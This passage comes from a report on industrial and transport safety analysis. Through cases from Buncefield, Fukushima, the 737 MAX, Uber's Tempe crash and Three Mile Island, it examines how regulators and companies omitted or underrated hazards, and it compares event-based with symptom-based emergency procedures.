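The main advantage of a list is that a manager and an inspector who look up the same chemical and check the quantity on site should agree on what the rule requires. A rule based on a plant's own hazard evaluation would be more flexible, but CSB acknowledged that both companies and the regulator would need experts to apply it.

EPA also gave technical and legal reasons. It told CSB that it had "insufficient technical information for developing criteria for identifying reactive substances". The law behind its rule required a "List of Substances", which EPA took to mean that it could not regulate whole classes of substances. EPA chose none of the 130 chemicals on its 1994 list for their reactivity, even though Congress had told it to consider reactivity.

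The cost argument came mainly from industry. In 1996 the trade associations for chemical manufacturers and oil companies told OSHA that the unions' proposals would greatly increase costs, especially for small businesses, without substantial benefits. Their objection had some merit for the proposal to add more rated chemicals, because the longer list would still have missed more than half of the incidents that CSB later counted. This is a better argument against lengthening the list than against replacing it. OSHA put the subject on its agenda in May 2001 and withdrew it that December.

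Regulators can instead define what a rule covers by a property, as can people who write legal definitions of AI incidents. OSHA already did this for flammable liquids and gases, which its rule covers as a class in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more. CSB suggested a similar class for highly reactive substances and mixtures, defined for example by a heat of reaction above 100 calories per gram, which is enough to heat the same weight of water from freezing to boiling. Such a rule would cover many unlisted mixtures, but CSB conceded that it might not cover contamination by an unexpected chemical.

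CSB also considered covering any process whose hazard evaluation shows that a catastrophe is possible. But a company would then have to evaluate the process before it knew whether the rule applied. A company that did this badly could conclude that it was exempt, so the rule would still need an outside criterion, such as the type of industry or its accident history, to determine who must do the evaluation.

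### The general duty clause

Beyond the specific federal rules, the "general duty clause" of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause does not depend on any list of chemicals, so an employer could be in violation of it after an accident like the one at Napp, even if the process safety rule did not apply.

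To use the clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that it could feasibly be removed or reduced. An industry standard can help prove recognition, but OSHA told CSB that it had found no agreed standard for managing reactive hazards. The clause was harder to enforce partly because of this gap in industry standards. OSHA can use other evidence, and the published literature on most of these hazards should help, but it has to make the argument case by case. The process safety rule, by contrast, sets out a 14-part programme that a company must follow before anything goes wrong.

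EPA has its own general duty clause, which does not limit companies' duties to the hazards in industry standards. EPA can issue orders under this clause before an accident if the danger is imminent and substantial. By the time of CSB's study, EPA had used that power for reactive hazards in only one situation.

On this evidence, the general duty clauses are useful for punishing a company that ignored a known danger, but they are a weak substitute for a rule that makes companies look for dangers. Listing a chemical is not enough either. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, was making hydroxylamine, which was on OSHA's list with a rating of 3. The company planned a 50% solution, but the concentration in one tank reached 86%, and hydroxylamine can decompose explosively at about 85%. The explosion in February 1999 killed five people. CSB found that the company had not adequately evaluated the hazard,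 so the hazard was listed but not controlled.

### Ammonium nitrate at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold farm supplies in the town of West, Texas. According to CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016), about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded after the fire heated it. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

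The site was subject to EPA's risk management rule because it had tanks of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas stored as a liquid. The rule did not cover the site's ammonium nitrate, according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. The ammonia tanks survived the blast. The Agricultural Retailers Association, an industry group, cited this in arguing against tighter rules, and said that applying OSHA's process safety rule to retail fertiliser sites would cost upwards of $100 million. But the unlisted ammonium nitrate killed 15 people, while the listed ammonia did no catastrophic harm.

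The association's other objections are about the purpose of the rules. In Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, the association argues that ammonium nitrate is a dry solid and "does not pose an air release hazard", the main hazard EPA's rule addresses. It adds that OSHA's process safety rule is for manufacturers and that OSHA could instead update its existing regulation for ammonium nitrate. These are reasonable points about where to put a new requirement, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave the chemical off EPA's list, because people living near a warehouse need protection from an explosion as much as from a gas cloud.

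CSB concluded that the existing rules and standards did not adequately protect the public from such an explosion. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) reports that EPA nevertheless left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 changes to its rule and planned no immediate action. The summary also reports that in February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, EPA told CSB that it intended to evaluate adding the chemical in a future action.

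### Reactive accidents since the study

The gap that CSB described in 2002 still existed in 2026. On 12 November 2024 a reactor exploded at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring for food. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the accident to a sugar ingredient. The sugar normally decomposed in the reactor at a controlled rate, giving off heat and carbon dioxide. That day the vent valve failed in the closed position and the gas could not escape, so the temperature and pressure rose. The sugar then decomposed faster and produced more heat and gas.

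The emergency relief system opened as intended but would have needed to be four times larger to prevent the explosion. The pressure reached 237 pounds per square inch in a vessel rated for 75. The explosion killed two people in a control room 40 feet away and threw the reactor's 2,000-pound shell into a residential yard.

Managers at the factory did not know that the ingredient could react in this way. They would not have learned it from the federal lists either, because neither OSHA's nor EPA's rule covers many caramel colouring processes. CSB argues that the hazard analysis and reviews of plant changes that the rules require would have given the reactor's designers better chances to discover the hazard, and that this should have led them to fit adequate pressure relief.

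This is plausible but uncertain. The factory had process safety policies that it failed to carry out, and it had lost much of what it learned in 2012 about the reactivity of another of its products. A legal requirement might have made managers take the policies more seriously, but a company can also evaluate a listed chemical badly, as Concept Sciences did.

Gaps in the rules also affect warehouses. In September 2024, water from a corroded sprinkler reached pool-treatment chemicals at a Bio-Lab warehouse in Conyers, Georgia, and started a fire. PROCESS Worldwide's *CSB releases final investigation report into 2024 chemical fires* cites local media reports that about 17,000 people were evacuated and 90,000 were advised to take shelter. CSB's *Status Change Summary* for a recommendation issued in July 2026 identifies the lack of federal coverage of reactive hazards as a contributing factor.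 According to AIHA (2026), CSB repeated its call for broader rules in a report on a 2020 toxic release in Conyers.

An accident in April 2026 closely resembles the one at Whitehall Leather. Workers at Catalyst Refiners in Institute, West Virginia, were closing down part of the site and disposing of leftover chemicals. They pumped two of the chemicals into a wastewater tank and then added diluted nitric acid. The mixture reacted, and emergency crews detected hydrogen sulfide at the site. Two workers died and four others were seriously injured. The site had no written procedure for disposing of the chemicals through the wastewater system, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*. The CSB is still investigating.

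### E. coli and hazards "reasonably likely to occur"

US food safety rules are broader than the chemical lists. Since 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the federal meat inspectorate, has required each meat plant to identify hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur" and to control them. The plant records these in a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. The definition can cover any contaminant, but the plant is the first to judge what is likely.

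*E. coli* O157:H7 is a strain of bacteria that can cause severe illness and death. FSIS had treated it as an illegal contaminant of ground beef since 1994, so it was a known hazard. A plant could still leave it out of its plan by judging that it was not reasonably likely to occur there, which in chemical plant safety is called screening out the hazard.

That judgement became much harder to defend after a government study in 2000. The study found the bacteria in 28% of animals arriving for slaughter and on 43% of beef carcasses, according to CIDRAP's *USDA says ground beef plants must add safety measures targeting E coli*. Ground beef often combines meat from several animals. If a batch came from five carcasses chosen at random, the chance that none had been contaminated would be about 6%. Washing and other treatment can remove bacteria before the meat is ground, but a plant that relies on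 such a step should include it in its plan.

A plant that relied on its own tests could have reached the wrong conclusion in good faith, much as 6,000 safe start-ups could reassure a chemical plant's manager. If 1% of a plant's samples would test positive and it tested 12 a year, it would have about an 89% chance of finding no positives that year. National data are much better at revealing a hazard that each plant rarely detects.

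On 7 October 2002, FSIS (2002) declared that the new data were a change that could affect plants' hazard analyses, and ordered every raw beef plant that had not yet reassessed its plan in light of them to do so. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that the requirement had previously applied only to producers of raw ground beef. The data describe animals and carcasses, so they do not show how many plans had omitted the bacteria. CIDRAP explains that under the order, a plant had to include a step to eliminate or reduce the bacteria unless it could show that they were not reasonably likely to occur. FSIS could require this without changing the definition of a hazard, because the new data made it harder for a plant to reasonably call the bacteria unlikely.

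The order also covered beef that processors tenderise with needles or blades, which can push bacteria from the surface into the middle of the meat, where cooking is less likely to kill them. Three outbreaks of illness linked to such beef followed or came to light within a few years. FSIS's *HACCP Plan Reassessment for Mechanically Tenderized Beef Products* (2005) then required producers to take the outbreaks into account at their next annual reassessment, according to the summary in Justia's *Food Safety and Inspection Service May 26, 2005* (2005). This was the third time FSIS had put the hazard in writing, after a warning in 1999 and the 2002 order.

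## Accident investigations that traced the loss to an omitted or underrated hazard

Checking accidents against a list of hazards shows how many the list missed, but not what its writers knew or why they left something out. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can demand documents and question staff. Official reports on a fuel depot, a nuclear power station, an airliner and a self-driving test car each describe an accident that a written analysis had omitted or underrated.

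### Buncefield

The Buncefield depot at Hemel Hempstead, north of London, stored petrol and other fuels that arrived by pipeline. At about seven in the evening on 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began receiving unleaded petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour. According to the July 2006 initial report of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent body that supervised the investigation, the tank's level gauge stopped changing at about three in the morning, although petrol was still flowing in. By about 5.20 the tank was full. An automatic system should have shut off the supply, but it apparently did not operate, and petrol poured out of the top and down the side.

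By 5.46 a cloud of vapour two metres deep was spreading in all directions. It exploded at 6.01, by which time about 400 cubic metres of petrol would have escaped at the recorded flow rates. The fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks, and 43 people were injured, according to the law firm CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.

Operators and planners had prepared for a different accident, in which escaped petrol would form a pool that might catch fire, and a surrounding wall, called a bund, would hold it while firefighters took control. The Board writes that a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank "was not considered a sufficiently credible scenario" for deciding what could be built nearby. The Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008) adds that neither the industry nor the regulator had considered vapour cloud explosions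 credible in emergency planning.

This assumption weakened the site's defences. A bund holds back liquid, but a thick vapour cloud soon flows over it. The fire pump house stood next to the tank's bund and downhill from it. Vapour probably entered the pump house and exploded, and the whole site lost its firefighting water.

According to the Board, operators and the regulator screened out the vapour cloud. They had considered one at the gantry where road tankers fill up, but judged it less dangerous to the neighbours than a large pool fire. By contrast, Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012) write in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* that hazard identification did not capture the scenario. Both accounts could be right if planners dismissed clouds from tanks in general and the site's analysts never considered what would happen if a tank overflowed.

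The overfilling itself was a listed hazard, as the tank's overfill cut-off shows, but it was not controlled. If the cut-off had worked, the mistaken belief about pools and clouds would have done no harm that night. The Board therefore gave priority to keeping fuel inside the tank.

### Atypical scenarios and early warnings

Paltrinieri and colleagues call the Buncefield explosion an "atypical" scenario, one that departs from what analysts normally expect. Their other main example is the 2001 ammonium nitrate explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France. Salzano (2010), in *Atypical major hazard scenarios and their inclusion in risk analysis*, notes that neither scenario appeared in its site's safety case, the document in which an operator explains to the regulator how it controls major hazards.

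Atypical accidents can have precedents. Ammonium nitrate had destroyed a factory at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and devastated the port of Texas City in 1947. In a note to the Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, the Board's chairman recalls that the Board at first shared the common view among British industry and experts that Buncefield was unprecedented. Other incidents with large clouds of petrol vapour soon came to light.

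Paltrinieri, Dechy and Salzano give three main reasons why analysts miss atypical scenarios: ignorance of such early warnings, underestimation of emerging risks, and reliance on the usual techniques, which do not lead analysts to unusual events.

The group's remedy is DyPASI (Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification). Analysts start with a bow-tie diagram, which has an event such as a leak in the middle, its possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Salzano describes drawing such diagrams without preconceptions about probability, so that unlikely branches stay in the first draft. The analysts then search accident databases, near-miss reports and research for events involving similar substances and equipment. They decide which of these events matter for their site, trace each one from cause to harm, and add any path that the diagram lacks. Finally,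 they look for safeguards along the new paths.

For a petrol depot, the first diagram might lead from "tank overflows" to "pool fire". After reading a report of a petrol vapour explosion at another depot, the team would add a second branch. They would then have to ask how to detect vapour outside the tank, since the bund does not detect it.

Past accidents can also reveal conditions that make a scenario worse. After Buncefield, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) worked with US regulators to review earlier explosions systematically. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* reports that a high proportion of the large ones happened in little or no wind. An analyst could add calm weather to the new branch, but would have had trouble identifying this pattern from a single accident.

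The method can only add hazards that have left some trace, and deciding which warnings matter is another screening stage. A team that doesn't consider petrol vapour explosions credible could find the relevant report and set it aside. Buncefield is also an easy test because the method's designers already knew which warning to look for.

In *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (2012), Paltrinieri argues that atypical accidents result from a series of failures at different levels of risk management, so identifying the scenario is not enough to prevent them. Paltrinieri's doctoral thesis, *Development of advanced tools and methods* (2012), therefore pairs DyPASI with REWI, a set of early-warning indicators. At a depot, one useful indicator might be how often a level gauge sticks, which could have prompted a repair even if nobody had heard of a petrol vapour explosion.

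### Fukushima Daiichi

The original design basis for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the station's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed reached about 14 to 15 metres. The four worst-affected reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Seawater flooded their emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

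The 2012 report of the commission appointed by Japan's parliament and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report both describe the warnings that preceded the accident. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site, close to the height of the one that later struck.

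TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind this figure. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and did not strengthen the station's defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Researchers had also found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland, which suggested that very large waves had struck this coast before.

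This is the clearest case of a hazard that was screened out, because the company calculated the scenario and then chose not to act on it. Under a loose matching rule, the accident would still count as listed, because "tsunami" had been in the design basis since the 1960s. But the assumed height was crucial because damage did not increase smoothly with water level. A nine-metre tsunami would have wrecked equipment near the shore but would not have reached the ground where those buildings stood.

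### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this in manual flight. If a sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. A wrong reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

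Boeing had listed unintended MCAS activation as a hazard. It rated the hazard "major", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That rating is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and means that a failure might, for example, reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The rating determined the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

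Boeing based the rating on how it expected pilots to respond. It assumed they would quickly notice the stabilizer moving, pull back on the control column, and use the trim switches to relieve the force on it. If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing also assumed that none of this would require exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

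Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column forces increase, without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, Indonesia, with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS, an automatic flight control function, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.

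A similar fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. That crew apparently did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down and needed constant force on the column to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the crew later switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

From the preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how pilots are affected by many alerts at once. Simultaneous alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to tell which procedure to carry out first. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced the same problem in 1979. The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a fault immediately and correctly, the FAA require them to consider every alert that could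 accompany it.

Boeing considered unintended MCAS activation but rated the hazard too low, so under this report's definitions it was screened out. The assessment that NTSB reviewed did not include a narrower scenario, in which one faulty sensor triggers both MCAS and a set of confusing alerts, so the analysts missed that scenario. The rating was also partly circular, as screening can be, because it assumed that the pilots would control the hazard.

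### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake.

The software predicted an object's path partly from a "goal" that depended on the type of object. A vehicle in a lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a crossing from someone's earlier movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

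The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her movement each time it changed the label, so it often treated her as stationary. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The system reported no sensor or software fault on that trip, so this is the kind of accident the car industry wrote ISO 21448 to address.

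Uber had nevertheless considered jaywalkers when training its vehicle operators. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies and learned to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests.

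Uber had therefore put the hazard in its training but left it out of its software design. The hazard was missed if judged by the software design, but listed and not controlled if judged by the training. The safeguard was an attentive operator, and the operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It gives her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

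Uber had also made itself more dependent on the operator. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Supervisors rarely checked the videos that showed whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so an occasional lapse was predictable. Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to respond correctly without adequately checking that people would.

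The fleet's accident records would not have revealed the gap. In the 18 months or so before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in none did the Uber car hit a pedestrian. Talking to the operators would have revealed the gap, because the warning signs were ordinary encounters with jaywalkers that ended safely.

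After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In the company's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the new version also kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and it included other improvements, so the simulation does not show how much the original software's inability to predict such crossings contributed to the crash.

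### Knowing the outcome

Readers of these reports already know that the tank exploded and the sea came over the wall, so the omitted hazard looks more obvious to them than it was beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how it affects judgements about precautions. They gave two groups essentially the same evidence about the risk of a flood. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told the other group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent.

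Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution worth taking, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning participants about hindsight bias made no significant difference. The participants read a short invented case, while professional investigators spend months on the evidence. Even so, a difference of 33 percentage points is large enough to justify caution about any claim that a company "should have known".

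The usual reply is that investigators can rely on documents written before the accident, and this holds for three of the four cases. TEPCO calculated the 15.7-metre figure in 2008, Boeing's "major" rating was part of its safety analysis for the aircraft, and Uber was training its operators to expect jaywalkers before the crash that killed one. None of this evidence depends on what people later remembered or claimed to have known.

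Buncefield is different because the earlier warnings were scattered incidents elsewhere. These were not obvious even in hindsight, since British experts still called the explosion unprecedented. This supports Paltrinieri and colleagues' view that the industry did not know about the earlier incidents.

Courts can disagree about how people should have acted even when documents show what information those people had and when. In 2022 a Tokyo court that knew about TEPCO's 2008 tsunami calculation ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the Fukushima disaster. An appeal court that also knew about the calculation overturned the judgment in 2025 and found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami on that scale.

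Investigators also choose which documents to emphasise. Suppose a company receives 100 equally serious warnings over several decades, ignores them all, and two come true. Investigators will find an ignored warning for each accident, although ignoring the other 98 did no harm.

Whether the company was reckless depends on the costs. If acting on each warning costs $1 million and each accident costs $10 billion, the company could have spent $100 million to avoid $20 billion in losses. If each accident costs only $10 million, the same spending would have avoided $20 million in losses. A possible flood at a nuclear plant is much closer to the first case, especially since some protection was fairly cheap. At Fukushima Daiichi, one air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working and helped save two other reactors.

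### The missing comparison group

Investigators mostly study failures, so their reports rarely show how common the same omission is at places that have had no accident. Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 10 have a major accident. Investigators find that nine of the 10 had ignored a warning. What this means depends on the other 990 plants, which nobody investigated:

| Share of the other plants that also ignored a warning | Accidents among plants that ignored one | Accidents among plants that did not |
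|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 108 (8.3%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |
| 90% | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

Ignoring a warning is associated with an accident rate about 74 times higher in the first row and with no difference in the second. The 10 accident reports would be identical in both cases.

The Board writes that safety planning at fuel depots like Buncefield had generally assumed pool fires, so the omission of vapour cloud explosions cannot explain why this depot exploded and the others did not. The stuck gauge and the failed cut-off better explain the difference. The omission helps explain why the site and its neighbours were so badly prepared when the cloud formed. Similarly, Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, so those assumptions cannot by themselves explain why the MAX crashed.

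An omission is still worth fixing when it is widespread, because the next gauge to fail could be at any depot. After the explosion, regulators inspected other British fuel storage sites and had issued three notices requiring improvements by June 2006. The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers check the assumptions about pilots for all other US-certified transport aircraft.

The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew, is a rare recorded case of a successful recovery. The aircraft had the same sensor fault, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew flew on using manual trim and landed safely, and the captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer.

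Few people outside the airline would probably have heard of this flight if the aircraft had not crashed on its next one. With this flight included, one of three crews saved the aircraft, whereas the two crashes alone would suggest that no crew could. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed, but the surviving crew's response is useful evidence about Boeing's assumption. The NTSB found that even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard.

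## Emergency procedures when the event is not the one they describe

In an emergency, pilots and control-room operators follow a written procedure. If its writers did not anticipate the event, the procedure may be useless or lead people to do the wrong thing. This happened in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and US regulators then required a different kind of emergency procedure.

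### A stuck valve and a misleading water level

The plant cooled its reactor with water under such high pressure that it did not normally boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure steady. Operators also used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system.

On 28 March 1979 the pressure rose and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. It failed to close when the pressure fell, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line, but they did not know there was a leak. A light in the control room indicated only that the relief valve had received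 the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The water level misled them too. As the pressure dropped, some water elsewhere in the system turned to steam and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water.

An emergency system had automatically started pumping water into the reactor. But the operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and parts of it may have exceeded 4,000 °F. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

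### No written event matched the readings

The plant's emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that each one dealt with a named event, such as a loss of coolant. Operators had to work out which event was happening before they knew which instructions to follow. That morning, none of the obvious candidates matched all the readings:

| Possible event | Reading that fitted | Reading that did not |
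|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck open | Pressure falling | Light suggested the valve was closed |
| Loss of coolant | Pressure falling | Water level rising, when operators expected it to fall |
| Too much water | Water level rising | Pressure falling |

The operators acted as if there was too much water, but the relief valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. Even the right diagnosis might not have been enough, because the procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. More than 100 alarms also went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

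Some investigations blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but did not consider this the fundamental cause. An earlier event supports the Commission's view. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes an event that began in almost exactly the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when Derivan, who wrote the paper, was shift supervisor. That crew also interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because the level in the pressurizer was rising. But their reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Because two crews at different plants made the same mistake, their shared training and procedures are a more likely explanation than individual carelessness.

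The hazard had also appeared in writing. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event could have damaged the core if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody passed the warnings on to the plants. A federal study of reactor accidents had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks in the design basis, and could have the same consequences. According to the Kemeny Commission, the study's figures implied that an accident like this should already have been expected, since the industry had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation. The accident was listed but not controlled if judged by that study, but closer to screened out if judged by the NRC's licensing reviews, which concentrated on large breaks.

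### One decision under each kind of procedure

According to an NRC summary of the period, the NRC sent plants nine bulletins between April and July 1979, some of which led to quick changes in emergency procedures. The NRC then required operating plants to reanalyse accidents and upgrade their emergency procedures. *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants* describes a need to cover emergencies that were more likely but less severe than those earlier procedures covered.

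The move to symptom-based procedures was a larger change than adding a better procedure for small leaks, which would have helped only with another small leak. With symptom-based procedures, operators respond to readings such as pressure and temperature, whether or not they know the cause. With function-based procedures, which are closely related, operators protect a few essential functions, such as cooling the core, removing heat from the plant and keeping the containment building intact. Most plants combine the two.

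The decision to cut the emergency water shows the difference. An operator following an event-based procedure first tries to identify what has happened. Pressure is falling, but the water level is rising and the valve appears to be closed, so the operator rules out a leak. The operator's remaining concern is overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut the flow.

Under a typical symptom-based procedure, the operator can cut the flow only if the water is well below its boiling point, the pressure is steady or rising, the pressurizer contains enough water, and the plant has a working way to remove heat. Suppose the pressure has fallen to 1,000 pounds per square inch, at which water boils at about 545 °F, and the water leaving the core is at 540 °F. That water is only about 5 degrees below boiling. If the procedure requires a margin of 50 degrees, the operator leaves the pumps running, however high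 the level in the pressurizer.

This works because a stuck valve, a cracked pipe and a leaking pump seal all lower the pressure, which brings the water closer to boiling. If the system contained too much water, the pressure would normally be high. At 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 650 °F, so water at 540 °F would be about 110 degrees below boiling, and the operator could safely reduce the flow if the other conditions were met. Operators can therefore use the rule to distinguish the dangerous case from the harmless one without having to identify either by name. The rule can sometimes keep the pumps running unnecessarily, which may force water out through the relief valves, but that is usually a much smaller problem than a damaged core.

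Knowing the cause still helps operators repair the damage. A leak and a broken steam pipe can both lower the pressure, but only the broken pipe calls for shutting off the affected steam generator. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concludes that the new approaches could work well in theory, but warns that different accidents can have the same symptoms. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe a sensible compromise at Canada's Point Lepreau plant, where operators use an event-specific procedure if they recognise the cause and have a procedure for it. A second set of procedures covers cases where critical readings are outside their limits.

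### What crews did when the procedures fell short

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested how crews coped with events that the newer procedures did not fully cover. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants took part in two simulated emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 cases from videotape.

In one emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a connected cooling system that was not designed for such high pressure. At the first plant, the procedure instructed crews to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how. The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the conditions for moving from one procedure to another did not always lead crews to it. That procedure also did not cover a further leak into another cooling system. Most crews looked for the leaks anyway, using plant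 diagrams and alarm printouts, while continuing with the written steps. Some noticed that the procedures were leading them in a loop and found a way out of it.

The other emergency combined a loss of the water supply that removes heat from the reactor system with a leaking relief valve on the pressurizer. The procedures gave no guidance on finding this leak, even though a leak through the same kind of valve had contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Most crews found it by noticing that the cooling already under way could not fully explain the reactor system's behavior.

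In one version, the procedure allowed crews to start a safety system manually if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and most let conditions get worse until they reached a point where the instructions were explicit. This is a drawback of detailed procedures, because people used to exact instructions may wait for one when they should act.

In every version of the emergencies, at least one crew, or about 10% of crews, had difficulty finding the problem and responding to it. With only about ten crews per version, a single failure is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%. Roth and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult emergencies, so their results do not show how often real events go beyond the procedures. They did not test the old event-based procedures for comparison. Their evidence does show that crews need to understand the plant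 as well as follow the steps, and that most of these crews did both.

Writing good symptom-based procedures also took years. In 1988 inspectors at Crystal River 3 in Florida found many technical and human-factors deficiencies in its emergency procedures, though they judged them adequate for continued operation. In November 1992, more than 13 years after Three Mile Island, the NRC was still telling plants about deficiencies in the industry's procedures. A plant could therefore adopt the symptom-based approach and still give its operators poor instructions, though these problems do not discredit the approach itself.

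### US Airways Flight 1549

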